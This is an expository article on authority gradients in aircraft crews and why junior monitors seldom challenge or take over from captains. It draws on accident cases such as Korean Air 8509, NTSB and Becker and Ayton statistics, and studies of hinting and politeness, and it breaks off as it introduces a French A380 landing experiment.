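# Authority gradients and the failure to take over control in teams that monitor automated systems

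## What are an authority gradient and a reallocation of control?

An authority gradient is the difference in rank, status or perceived right to decide between members of a team, and it is steep when that difference is large. Aviation researchers began using the idea in the 1970s to help explain why a crew member who sees something going wrong may say little and not take over the controls. A reallocation of control is a transfer of control from one person or machine to another. Whoever has control may offer it, a superior may order the change, or a colleague may take it. Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where recorders preserve what each person said and did, but the problem exists wherever a team monitors an aircraft, a ship, an industrial plant or an AI system.

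A much-discussed case is Korean Air Cargo flight 8509, a Boeing 747 freighter that left London Stansted for Milan on the evening of 22 December 1999. A faulty navigation unit fed wrong data to the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far an aircraft is banking and pitching. According to *Aircraft Accident Report No:3/2003* (2003), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the captain's indicator showed level wings for the whole flight. The first officer's indicator was working. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous Roll-attitude Indication Cited In Loss of Control of B-747 Freighter* (2004) gives the order of events from the full report. An alarm that compares the two pilots' instruments sounded about 17 seconds after takeoff, and nobody remarked on it. It sounded several more times. The captain, who was flying, turned left in cloud and darkness and kept the control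 wheel to the left. The flight engineer said in Korean, "Bank is not working", then "bank, bank", then something about the standby indicator. The first officer answered air traffic control but said nothing about the bank. Neither pilot tried to level the wings. About a minute after takeoff, the aircraft hit the ground banked almost 90 degrees, killing all four people on board.

Another crew had met the same fault earlier that day, on the flight in from Tashkent. Their captain heard the alarm, compared his indicator with the standby instrument and the first officer's, saw that his own was wrong, and handed control to the first officer. A cross-check is a comparison of an action or an automated output with an independent source of information. Here, the cross-check led the captain to offer a reallocation of control himself. He also had daylight and a clear horizon, according to the AAIB's analysis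 (reproduced by James Albright, a pilot who writes on flight safety). The two crews' situations were therefore not equally difficult.

At Stansted, nobody offered to hand over control. The first officer could have raised a challenge, a spoken objection to what a colleague or a machine is doing. Or he could have attempted a takeover, in which a monitor assumes control without waiting for an offer. Albright writes that simulator tests showed the aircraft was recoverable until well into the flight.

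### Steep, shallow and inverted gradients

Aviation writers usually credit the phrase "trans-cockpit authority gradient" to Elwyn Edwards, a British ergonomist, and date it to the 1970s. The original text is hard to find. Antti, a member of a pilots' forum, searched for it in 2023, unsure whether it dated from 1975 or 1988, and found only other people's citations.

Rank is one of several sources of the gradient. Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2* lists age, experience, proficiency, confidence, assertiveness and physical size. On flight 8509, nearly all the known differences favored the captain. The captain was 57 and had 13,490 flying hours, while the first officer was 33 and had 1,406, only 195 of them on the 747.

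Albright illustrates a steep gradient with a story from Robert Gandt's book *Skygods*. In 1971 Jim Wood, a new first officer at Pan American, was flying with a senior captain who was approaching Honolulu with the wheels still up. Wood said nothing at 1,500 feet or at 1,000 feet. At 600 feet he asked whether the captain wanted the landing gear down. The captain swore at him, waited two and a half seconds and ordered the gear down, which made Wood laugh. Three days later the chief pilot told Wood to keep his mouth shut if he wanted to keep his job, so the airline was helping to maintain the gradient.

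In an inverted gradient, the subordinate dominates the nominal leader, so the leader may be the one who needs to object. Albright's example is Northwest Airlines flight 1482 at Detroit in 1990. The captain had just returned after six years away, to a new employer and an airport he did not know well. His first officer, who was still on probation, exaggerated his own record, and the captain let him lead. Their plane strayed onto a runway and collided with another plane.

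A shallow gradient, where the difference in authority is small, has advantages. NHS Leadership Academy's *3.1. Leadership as Position*, a course page for health service staff, recommends it for problems with no obvious remedy. But shallow gradients have also led to accidents. Psych Safety's *CAP 737*, a summary of the British aviation regulator's human factors handbook, cites Delta flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988, where the crew chatted about other things at critical moments. Albright recalls two easy-going colleagues who flew to Africa and landed without enough fuel for the next leg because each assumed the other had taken care of it. John Frearson, a former Korean Air pilot interviewed in Flight Safety Australia's *The bonfire of the inadequacies*, says that a colleague of the same rank may also keep quiet because he feels that speaking up would demean his friend.

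Albright's conclusion that the captain should have slightly more authority than the crew sounds sensible, but it rests on cases and his own career. Nobody measured the gradient in any of these cockpits, so the writers inferred it afterwards from what the crew said and how the flight ended. Writers who use this method will tend to find a steep gradient wherever a junior person was silent.

### Command and the task of flying

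A pilot's rank is separate from their task in the cockpit. Becker (2024) describes both in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*. The captain holds legal command of the flight, and the first officer is second in command. The pilot flying operates the controls or the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. Either pilot can take either role. Airlines usually swap the roles from one flight to the next, so the junior pilot monitors the senior one on about half of all flights.

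A monitoring captain who dislikes what he sees can take the aircraft by right of command, but a monitoring first officer, who has the same duty to watch, does not think he has that right. Serious accidents happen more often when the captain is flying, though rank is not the only difference between the two arrangements. Becker summarises three explanations from a 2018 review by Beveridge and colleagues. A captain who is flying has less attention left for keeping track of the situation and making decisions. The first officer monitoring him usually has less experience and so loses track more easily. Status may also stop the first officer from speaking up. Any of these could lead to an uncorrected error.

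A takeover can also be dangerous, because if two pilots with separate controls move them at the same time, the aircraft receives a dual input and neither pilot has full control.

### The origin of crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in communication, leadership and mutual checking. It grew out of accidents in which the crew had the necessary information but failed to use it. Becker cites the 1977 runway collision of two 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after one captain overrode his crew's concerns. In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he worked on a landing gear problem. His first officer and flight engineer hinted repeatedly that fuel was running low. He did not realize this until the engines began to stop, and ten people died in the crash.

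The US National Transportation Safety Board responded by asking for "participative management for Captains and assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers". *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people in the field regard a 1979 NASA workshop on authoritarian captains and poor teamwork as the birthplace of CRM. United began the first full airline programme in 1981 and, according to Becker, the training became compulsory for all pilots in 1995. However, two large reviews could not establish whether it makes organisations safer. The board's recommendation covers how captains listen and how juniors speak, but not what a junior should do if the captain carries on anyway.

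### Four steps from error to correction

A rescue by a monitor has up to four steps, and each can fail separately. The monitor must detect the error; call the chance of that *d*. Having detected it, the monitor must voice it (*v*). The person in control may then respond and put things right (*r*). If not, the monitor may take over (*t*). Each letter after the first is the chance of that step given that the rescue has got that far. If no one takes over without speaking first, then

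P(correction) = d × v × [r + (1 − r) × t]

The first two terms are multiplied because the monitor has to do both. The bracket covers the two ways a spoken warning can succeed. Either the person in control acts on it, or, in the remaining 1 − r of cases, the monitor takes over. The values in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works and don't describe a real crew.

| Invented case | d | v | r | t | P(correction) |
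|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Monitor readier to take over | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Monitor readier to speak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Captain who rarely responds | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Same captain, monitor readier to take over | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Same captain, monitor readier to speak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

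With a captain who usually listens, a modest rise in speaking up (from 0.7 to 0.9) helps slightly more than a fivefold rise in takeovers, because most warnings work and few cases reach the point of taking over. With a captain who rarely responds, takeovers help far more. Greater readiness to take over nearly triples the chance of a correction, while speaking up more often mostly adds warnings that the captain ignores. Flight 8509 looks like the second case, since the captain gave no sign of acting on anything the flight engineer said.

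The formula is a simplification that leaves out time, even though the flight engineer's first warning came only about 21 seconds before impact. It also assumes that every takeover fixes the problem, but Albright describes a Southwest Airlines captain who, in 2013, took control from her first officer just above the runway and flew the aircraft into the ground nose wheel first. If the monitor might take over without speaking, the formula needs an extra term, d × (1 − v) × s, where *s* is the chance of a silent takeover.

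Rank mainly lowers *v* and *t*, because objecting to a superior is awkward and taking the controls from one is much worse. Rank can also lower *r* if a captain gives little weight to a warning because of who gave it.

Unclear roles lower *d* when each person believes that somebody else is watching, and lower *t* when nobody is sure who has control or who may take it. The maintenance work on flight 8509's aircraft is an example of the first problem with little authority gradient. A Korean ground engineer and two British contractors shared the repair. They fixed a displaced connector in the captain's indicator, and the instrument then passed its test, but the fault was in the navigation unit that supplied it. According to Flight Safety Australia, the engineers made untested assumptions about one another's competence. The AAIB listed the unclear division of responsibility among the causes.

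Even when roles are clear, people can try less hard at a task because others are also responsible for it, which psychologists call social loafing. This lowers *d*, and it can also lower *v* if each person waits for another to speak. It is the persistent problem with human redundancy, which assigns two or more people to the same check so that one may catch what another misses.

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, and it lowers *d*. A monitor makes an omission error by failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error by following an automated instruction that other available information contradicts. The bias can also lower *r*, when the person in control believes the machine over a colleague. If the machine itself has control and one person watches it, the chance of a correction reduces to d × t, because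 an ordinary autopilot cannot act on a spoken objection.

### Why silence does not prove a steep gradient

The first officer of flight 8509 is often given as the standard example of a junior pilot too intimidated to speak, and some evidence supports that reading. Aviation Today (2003) reports from the investigation that the captain rebuked him several times before takeoff, in terms that Korean listeners found derogatory. The AAIB judged that the captain had contributed to "setting a tone which discouraged further input" from the others, especially the first officer.

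The investigators' causal finding, however, was that he either failed to monitor the aircraft's attitude or monitored it and failed to alert the captain. They could not tell whether the failure was at *d* or at *v* in the formula, and called it "a matter of conjecture" in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. He was new to the aircraft, and in the critical seconds he was answering a change of radio frequency while the captain was telling him to ask for radar guidance. It was also after half past three in the morning in Seoul, and Flight Safety Australia suggests fatigue as a possible reason for his passivity but concedes that there is no proof.

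The evidence about who cancelled the alarms is too uncertain to settle the matter. Aviation Today reports that the first officer cancelled the comparator alarm soon after takeoff, which would mean that he had at least heard it. But the official wording quoted by Flight Safety Australia, about a later alarm that stopped in mid-tone, attributes the cancellation only to "the crew". Even if the first officer did silence an alarm, he could have done so without understanding it.

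Korean culture is a popular but weak explanation. Frearson, who flew for the airline for 11 years, thinks it is simplistic and points out that three months earlier, at Bangkok, a pilot in an Australian crew also failed to speak up, despite having a strong union and plenty of seniority. The claim that the first officer would rather have died than displease his captain comes from a television documentary that Albright quotes.

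The authority gradient alone does not easily explain the flight engineer's behavior. He also ranked below the captain and witnessed the captain's bad temper, and he spoke up four times. But he had far more experience than the first officer, and the recorded rebukes were not directed at him, so his speaking up does not rule out that the first officer was intimidated. To tell whether a monitor missed an error or saw it and held back, researchers need either a survivor who can describe what he noticed or a simulator experiment that varies the rank of the pilot at the controls while keeping the workload and the crew's skill the same.

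## How often do accidents involve a monitor who did not intervene?

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them (84%), at least one crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's error.

The 84% applies only to the 37 accidents the board studied. The airlines concerned had 293 accidents in those years. The board carried out major investigations of 75 and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in those 37. The 31 accidents make up 41% of the 75 major investigations, and the true figure could be higher because nobody coded the other 38. Other bodies' figures fall between these two. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) cites the Flight Safety Foundation's finding of inadequate monitoring and cross-checking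 in 63% of approach and landing accidents. It also cites the International Civil Aviation Organization's finding of inadequate monitoring in half of the accidents in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground.

The NTSB staff identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. They counted 232 as primary errors, such as descending too low, and 70 as failures to monitor or challenge a primary error. First officers were responsible for 54 of those failures, captains for 10 and flight engineers for 6. In 53 cases, the monitor did not catch or challenge an error that the board had already named as a cause of the accident.

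Monitors failed to challenge 28 of 51 tactical decision errors (55%), compared with 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%). Both figures are minimums, because NTSB staff left out cases with too little evidence. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were omissions, such as a captain's failure to abandon a poor approach. The NTSB suggests that an omission gives the monitor no clear moment to speak, so he waits and hopes that the captain will act. A first officer may also worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority, which is less of a problem when he points out a forgotten switch.

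The board could not tell whether the silent monitors had missed the errors or had seen them and held back. It therefore could not separate *d* from *v* in the earlier formula. The British investigators had the same problem with flight 8509.

A figure like 84% also needs a comparison with flights that ended safely. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure he saw. Dismukes and Berman report 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, and someone corrected only 18% of them. Every flight had at least one lapse in monitoring. On eight flights the crew continued an unstable approach past the point where the airline's rules required them to abandon it, and all eight landed without an accident. Most of the 899 deviations were trivial, and the most common monitoring lapse was a late or missing call of "1,000 feet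 to go" before the aircraft levelled off. Still, unchallenged deviations are normal, so finding one in an accident does not prove that it caused the accident. The 53 failures to catch a causal error are better evidence than the 84%, although investigators already knew how each flight had ended when they decided which errors were causal.

### Accidents with the captain flying

If rank inhibits monitors, accidents should be more common when the junior pilot is monitoring the senior one. The NTSB found that the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents it studied (81%), although pilots usually take turns. To check for other explanations, its staff excluded 22 accidents in which the captain had taken over during the emergency, the crew had made a causal error while taxiing (when the captain normally steers), or weather had played a part. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If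 each pilot flew half the time, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The board nevertheless reasonably declined to draw any conclusion. Fifteen accidents is a small number, and the crews were unusual in other ways. Of the 16 crews with adequate records, 7 were on their first flight together, while figures from four airlines suggested that 3% to 11% would be normal. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position. Inexperience and unfamiliarity with the captain, as well as rank, could explain why a first officer failed as a monitor.

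Earlier evidence was mixed on whether incidents were more common with the captain or the first officer flying. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) describes a 1982 study by Orlady of 245 incidents that pilots had reported themselves. Takeoff problems were more common with the captain flying, but landing incidents and most kinds of altitude error were more common with the first officer flying. Near collisions were more common with the captain flying in some phases of flight and with the first officer flying in others. In most cases a monitoring failure came before the serious part of the incident, whoever was flying.

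Jentsch and colleagues found a clearer imbalance in *Who is flying this plane anyway?* (1999), which draws on more than 300 incident reports. Of the 221 incidents in which a crew error could have compromised safety, 142 (64%) happened with the captain flying. Captains lost track of the situation more often and made more tactical errors when flying than when monitoring. The researchers attributed this mainly to workload, but also thought first officers were somewhat ineffective at monitoring and challenging captains. A later study by Boss (2012) found no link between role and accidents among 50 major US accidents from 1991 to 2010, though the sample was too small to exclude a moderate effect.

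### The largest set of events

Becker and Ayton assembled a much larger sample from a commercial database in Hamburg. They wanted events in which either pilot could have been flying and the crew's actions might have mattered, so they excluded most events on the ground, collisions between aircraft, and events that the database attributed only to technical failure or fire. They also excluded military and small aircraft. This left 2,293 events from 2000 to 2020, mainly runway excursions, hard landings, losses of control and flights into terrain. They could tell from reports or descriptions who was flying in 841 of these events.

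| Type of event | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull losses (aircraft destroyed or beyond repair) | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Incidents | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |

The captain was flying in 72 of the 90 fatal events (80%). The captain was also flying in most events in each of the five regions compared, from 66% in North America to 83% in South America and the Caribbean.

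They also judged that poor teamwork had contributed to 730 of the 834 events they could assess (87.5%), close to the NTSB's 84%. This category included cases in which one pilot erred and the other had a realistic chance to step in but did not do so effectively. Across all events, poor teamwork was no more closely associated with the captain flying than with the first officer flying. An association with the captain flying appeared only in hull losses, where the captain was flying in 82% of those with a teamwork problem and 57% of those without one, though the 57% comes from only 21 aircraft.

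### Who took control from whom

In 110 of the 841 events, one pilot took over control from the other or both used their controls at once. Becker and Ayton found 55 announced changes of control. The captain took over from the first officer in 52, and the reverse happened in 3. The other 55 events were dual inputs. The pilots made inputs in the same direction in 33 of these, such as when both were braking, and opposed each other in 22.

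The published counts allow a comparison of takeovers by who was flying first. Captains took over 52 times and first officers 3 times, but the captain was the original pilot flying in more events, so first officers had more opportunities to take over. The difference in their rates of taking over is therefore even larger than the counts suggest.

| Pilot flying at first | Events | Monitor took over | Monitor joined in on the controls | Neither |
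|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 335 | 52 (16%) | 42 (13%) | 241 (72%) |
| Captain | 506 | 3 (0.6%) | 13 (3%) | 490 (97%) |

When the captain was flying, the first officer made no recorded use of the controls in 97% of these events. Some events gave him no time to act, and some of the changes of control may have been planned handovers, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The gap is also consistent with a 1995 simulator study by Palmer and colleagues, cited by Becker and Ayton, in which captains initiated more transfers of control than first officers.

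Accident files are a poor guide to how well takeovers work, because a takeover that prevents an accident usually leaves no file. If first officers took over rarely but always succeeded, they would appear in the files as never taking over at all. The 52 captains all took control, but the files include them only because the event happened anyway. The counts therefore cannot show whether captains are better or worse than first officers at rescuing a flight. It is still more likely that first officers seldom try, and pilots surveyed by Becker described a general reluctance to take control from a colleague.

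### How much the coding matters

The changes of control also affect the headline figure of 71%, because Becker and Ayton assigned each event to the pilot whose control input mattered for the outcome. If a first officer bounced a landing and the captain took over and crashed, they counted the captain as flying. They counted all 55 dual inputs that way too.

To test the effect, they counted the first officer as the pilot flying in all 107 affected events. This reduced the captain's share to 58% (490 events, against 351 for the first officer). It overcorrects slightly, because the captain had been flying from the start in 13 of the dual inputs. Sorting every event by who was flying first gives the captain 506 events and the first officer 335, so the captain's share is 60%. About half of the captain's excess over an even split therefore comes from events in which the first officer was flying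 first.

The pilots' original role assignment is better for measuring whether monitors intervene. A captain who grabs the controls from a first officer just above the runway is a monitor who intervened, and counting him as the pilot flying misclassifies a failed intervention as an accident with the captain flying.

### Do captains really fly half the time?

Even 60% means little without knowing how many flights captains fly. Let *C* be the number of events with the captain flying, *F* the number with the first officer flying, and *s* the captain's share of all comparable flights. The event rate with the captain flying, divided by the rate with the first officer flying, is

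rate ratio = (C / F) × (1 − s) / s

A ratio of 1 means the two arrangements are equally risky. Becker and Ayton assume *s* is one half. They checked this using collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of the 30 strikes for which they could identify the pilot flying, and the first officer in the other 16.

That result is consistent with an even split, but with only 30 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 66%. Based on the strikes, it is therefore unlikely that captains fly 71% of all flights, the share that would fully account for the headline figure, but 60% remains possible. The table shows what difference the share makes.

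| Captain's share of flights | All events, as coded | All events, by who was flying first | Hull losses, as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 66% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

If captains fly 60% of flights, the effect disappears when one sorts the events by who was flying first. Some evidence supports the 60% figure. Dismukes and Berman found the captain flying on 37 of their 60 flights (62%). They calculated a 7% probability that an imbalance this large would occur by chance, and suggested that captains may fly more in bad weather or may have chosen to fly because somebody was watching.

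Becker and Ayton's data allow another check, which is less reassuring than the wildlife strikes. Events that no crew could have prevented should also reflect how captains and first officers ordinarily divide the flying. The captain was flying in 45 (63%) of the 71 such events where the pilot flying is known. Part of this surplus may be artificial, because captains often take over when something breaks and are then coded as the pilot flying. Among hull losses alone, the split was 9 to 10, but those numbers are very small.

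Weather also complicates the comparison, because the NTSB notes that captains may keep difficult landings for themselves and that some airlines require them to. If captains fly more of these landings, they will have more of the accidents without being any less safe. Bird strikes do not correct for this because they also happen on clear days. Even a thousand of them would measure the captain's share of ordinary flights, not their share of landings on wet runways in a crosswind.

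These doubts affect the hull-loss figure least, because its ratio stays at about 2 even if captains fly 66% of flights. However, Becker and Ayton did not break down the changes of control by severity, so anyone sorting the hull losses by who was flying before control changed would need to go back to their event lists.

### Missing roles and judgements made afterwards

The researchers could not tell who was flying in 1,452 of the 2,293 events, or 63%. This information was missing most often for minor events; they knew who was flying in 44% of hull losses but only 16% of incidents. For captains to have been flying in half of all events, they would have to have been flying in just 38% of the unknown cases, and such a complete reversal seems unlikely. A weaker bias is plausible, however, because international rules do not require investigators to record who was flying, and investigators may be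 more inclined to do so when they suspect that the crew worked badly together.

Becker and Ayton also judged that the pilots could have prevented 797 of 907 events (87.9%). Where the investigators had not said so, Becker, an airline pilot and former safety manager, decided from the report. An independent examiner reviewed 32 events and agreed with every judgement of preventability and all but two of those about teamwork. Becker and the examiner were both experienced pilots, but their agreement does not rule out hindsight bias, since both knew that the aircraft had left the runway or hit the ground. "Preventable" also covers errors that the pilot flying could have avoided alone, so the 87.9% does not measure how often a monitor should have stepped in.

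### A rising share and a falling accident rate

The captain's share of events showed a statistically significant rise between 2000 and 2020. Becker and Ayton take this as evidence that the problem has grown despite decades of CRM, but the share can rise even when events become less frequent. Suppose an airline system has 60 events a year with captains flying and 40 with first officers flying, and years later it has 30 and 10. The captain's share has risen from 60% to 75%, but if the number of flights is unchanged, flying has become safer with either pilot at the controls.

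The fatal accident rate fell from about 3 per million flights in the 1960s to less than 1 by 1990 and below 0.5 from 2000. CRM might have helped more when first officers were flying, perhaps because captains became better monitors. Captains might also have started to fly a larger share of flights, or investigators might have changed what they recorded. A data series that begins in 2000 cannot separate these possibilities because it doesn't cover the period before CRM training became compulsory in 1995.

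### Workload, expertise and status

Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on whether it matters which pilot flies, in *Command and Control*. They screened 673 reports and kept 16, which described 18 studies. Sixteen of the studies found a significant relationship between role and some measure of performance. The other two were both reviews of accidents or incidents, one of them by Boss. The review's three explanations, mentioned earlier, imply different points at which a rescue should fail.

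Workload mainly affects the captain. When he is also flying, he is more likely to make an error and less likely to take in a warning about it (a lower *r*). The NTSB cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. *Who is flying this plane anyway?* adds that the pilot flying, of either rank, was more likely to lose track of the situation than the pilot monitoring. When the first officer is flying, the captain has more attention to spare for decisions. These effects can occur even if the first officer is not afraid to challenge the captain.

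If expertise is the problem, the first officer fails to detect the error (a lower *d*). In *Role Playing*, an account of the review, Werfelman (2018) reports that captains detected errors at a higher rate than first officers. Less experienced monitors may misjudge a risk or the time left to deal with it. Some studies suggested that junior first officers took on too much to look competent, and then monitored badly.

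Status should lower *v* and *t*. According to Werfelman, the reviewers argue that a first officer monitoring a captain faces two obstacles, the captain's rank and the extra standing that comes from flying. A captain monitoring a first officer faces only the second. The review also describes a 1998 study in which monitors were more assertive about an external threat than about an error by the pilot flying. Embarrassment could plausibly explain this, since pointing out a thunderstorm doesn't require blaming anyone, but a thunderstorm may also be easier to see than a colleague's mistake.

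Berman's cockpit observations include captains and first officers in both roles, pilot flying and pilot monitoring. According to the review, the two ranks were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring, and the pilot flying may be too busy to watch the other pilot. The ranks did differ in how likely they were to challenge errors by the pilot flying.

| Deviations caught by | Captain | First officer |
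|---|---|---|
| The pilot monitoring, out of those made by the pilot flying | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| The pilot flying, out of those made by the pilot monitoring | 6.2% | 8.5% |

Dismukes and Berman found that, when monitoring, captains caught more than twice the share of the other pilot's errors that first officers did, a statistically significant difference. When flying, first officers corrected captains at least as often as captains corrected first officers. If rank alone or expertise alone explained the difference, first officers would correct less in both roles. The near-equal rates among flying pilots are only weak evidence against these explanations, because a pilot who is busy flying catches so few of the other pilot's errors that an effect of rank would hardly show.

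Crews made about as many deviations in flight with the captain flying as with the first officer flying, so captains did not appear to fly any worse on these ordinary flights. But monitoring first officers left 87.9% of the flying pilot's deviations uncorrected, while monitoring captains left 72.1%. The ratio between these rates is about 1.2, much lower than the ratio of 4 for hull losses. The difference could compound if an accident requires several uncorrected errors in a row, reaching a ratio of about 2.2 with four independent errors. However, errors in a real accident are rarely independent, and a missed altitude call is a poor proxy for a captain's decision to continue a dangerous approach.

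The study also used only one observer, so nobody could check his reliability. The researchers did not interview the pilots about the deviations afterwards. The first officers' 12.1% could mean that they noticed fewer deviations than the captains did, that they noticed as many and kept quiet, or some of each.

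## Why do people who notice a problem stay silent or only hint at it?

Researchers have tested whether people who stay silent missed the error or noticed it and held back, by showing people errors and recording their responses. They have used written scenarios, pictures of cockpit displays and medical simulations in which a senior doctor makes scripted mistakes.

Many monitors mention a problem, but too mildly to change anything. In January 1982, the first officer of Air Florida flight 90 noticed during takeoff from Washington that something was wrong. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) recounts that he told his captain, "that don't seem right, does it?" He raised the matter repeatedly, always hedging. The captain continued the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a bridge and crashed into the Potomac River. In the earlier formula, the first officer completed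 step *v* by voicing the problem, but a warning phrased as a mild question probably had a low *r*, the chance that the captain would act on it.

### Doubt, fear and politeness

Milanovich and colleagues attribute the behavior of junior pilots to status generalisation, the tendency to treat a difference in rank as evidence of a difference in competence, even at tasks unrelated to the rank. They tested this by giving student aviators two colleagues' biographies, which differed only in the label "pilot" or "copilot". The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and also on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it seemed unrelated to flying.

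In a cockpit, this would make the first officer doubt his own reading of the situation and the captain give that reading less weight. The Flight Safety Foundation cites earlier studies in which first officers tended to doubt themselves, while captains were presumed competent. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018) gives the example of First Air flight 6560, which crashed in the Canadian Arctic in 2011. The relatively inexperienced first officer had noticed that the aircraft was drifting off course, but the captain continued the approach.

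Some arithmetic shows how rank can weaken a monitor's confidence in something he has seen. Suppose the two pilots disagree about whether the aircraft is on course, and that either answer was equally likely beforehand. The first officer is right 80% of the time, the captain 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the first officer is the one who is right is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

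If rank leads the first officer to think that the captain is right 98% of the time, his estimate of the chance of a serious error falls from 31% to about 8%. A 31% chance is ample reason to ask a question, but at 8% he may let it go, even though asking would do little harm compared with an accident. This calculation applies only if the captain has considered the matter. In practice, a captain who is doing nothing about a problem may not have noticed it, and the first officer may mistake inattention for a judgement.

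The biography experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured what students expected of strangers they had read about, and nobody had to decide whether to speak up. Teaching ability is also a poor example of an unrelated skill, because captains teach first officers. Captains are usually more experienced, so some deference is reasonable.

A monitor who trusts his own reading may still stay silent or only hint at a problem because he fears reprisal. Jim Wood was nearly punished for speaking up at Pan American. The Flight Safety Foundation lists career pressure among the obstacles to speaking up, along with first officers' sensitivity to a captain's dismissive remarks or silence.

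Politeness requires neither doubt nor fear. In 1987 the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that people soften remarks that threaten a listener's "face", roughly his public self-image. They expressed the weight of such a threat as

W = D + P + R

where *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the remark imposes on the listener in their culture. The greater the weight, the more indirect the speaker should be. Because power is one of the terms, this theory also predicts that juniors will hint more than seniors. That pattern therefore cannot show which explanation is right, but they differ in other ways.

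| Explanation | What the junior privately believes | What should make him more direct |
|---|---|---|
| Status generalisation | He is probably wrong | Independent evidence that he is right |
| Fear of reprisal | He is right but will suffer for saying so | A senior with no power over his career |
| Politeness | He is right but should not embarrass anyone | A less embarrassing error, or no audience |

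Status generalisation lowers both *v* and *r*, because the junior says less and the senior discounts what he does say. Fear mainly lowers *v*. Politeness may lower *r* while leaving *v* high, since a softened warning is easier to miss. Politeness can also silence people of high rank, such as captains, who have little reason to fear a first officer's revenge or to defer to his expertise. Becker cites a survey by Bienefeld and Grote in which some captains had kept quiet to preserve a good atmosphere, including one who said he "didn't want to be the bad guy".

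### One error worded in six ways

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, asked 157 male pilots from three US airlines what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake. Each pilot read eight short incidents from the position of the pilot monitoring and wrote down exactly what he would say. In one incident, the pilot flying stays on course towards heavy rain 25 miles ahead, in an area with reported thunderstorms. The 69 captains read that a first officer was flying, and the 88 first officers read the same story about a captain. The researchers sorted the requests into six kinds, from the most direct to the least.

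| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Statement of the crew's obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Suggestion to the crew | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Question | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains most often gave commands, and first officers most often hinted. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, the project's final report, that captains used commands three times as often as first officers did, and that first officers used hints three times as often as captains. When pilots proposed to do something themselves, such as calling air traffic control, captains announced it 91% of the time, while first officers asked permission 57% of the time. Fischer and Orasanu repeated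 the exercise with about 30 women and found that rank, not gender, accounted for how direct the pilots were.

Both ranks became more direct as the danger increased. Commands made up 47% of captains' requests in low-risk incidents and 63% in high-risk ones. Among first officers, the three most direct kinds of request together rose from 24% to 47%. Much of that increase came from statements of the crew's obligation, which went from 4% to 16%. But hints were still first officers' most common response to high-risk errors.

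Self-doubt is unlikely to explain this difference. First officers and captains agreed about how risky the incidents were, and each scenario stated a goal, such as keeping the aircraft out of the storm. The first officers therefore knew that something had to change, but still left the captain to work out what. This suggests they hinted out of politeness or fear, at least in these scenarios. In a real cockpit, nobody tells the monitor that the problem is real, so self-doubt could matter much more.

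The evidence that pilots hint out of politeness is mixed, however. If they hint to spare a colleague's feelings, they should hint more when the mistake is embarrassing, such as flying through an assigned altitude. Captains facing embarrassing errors used more hints but also more commands. First officers were more direct about embarrassing errors when the risk was low. When the risk was high, they hinted more, as the theory predicts, although that is when hinting is most dangerous. The embarrassing errors were also bigger, so some pilots may have responded to their size. This part of the analysis also covers only the 107 pilots who rated the incidents' risk and embarrassment as the researchers had intended.

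The pilots wrote only their opening remark, and they did so without time pressure. Fischer points out that a first officer whose hint failed might well have been blunter the second time. The study therefore shows how monitors begin a challenge but gives little evidence of how they would continue it.

### Landing decisions with an A380 captain

A French experiment tested how a captain's rank affects a junior pilot's decisions as well as his speech. The junior pilot had to decide whether to land or go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. Either pilot can call for a go-around, and the crew must then carry it out, so a first officer can in principle stop a landing.

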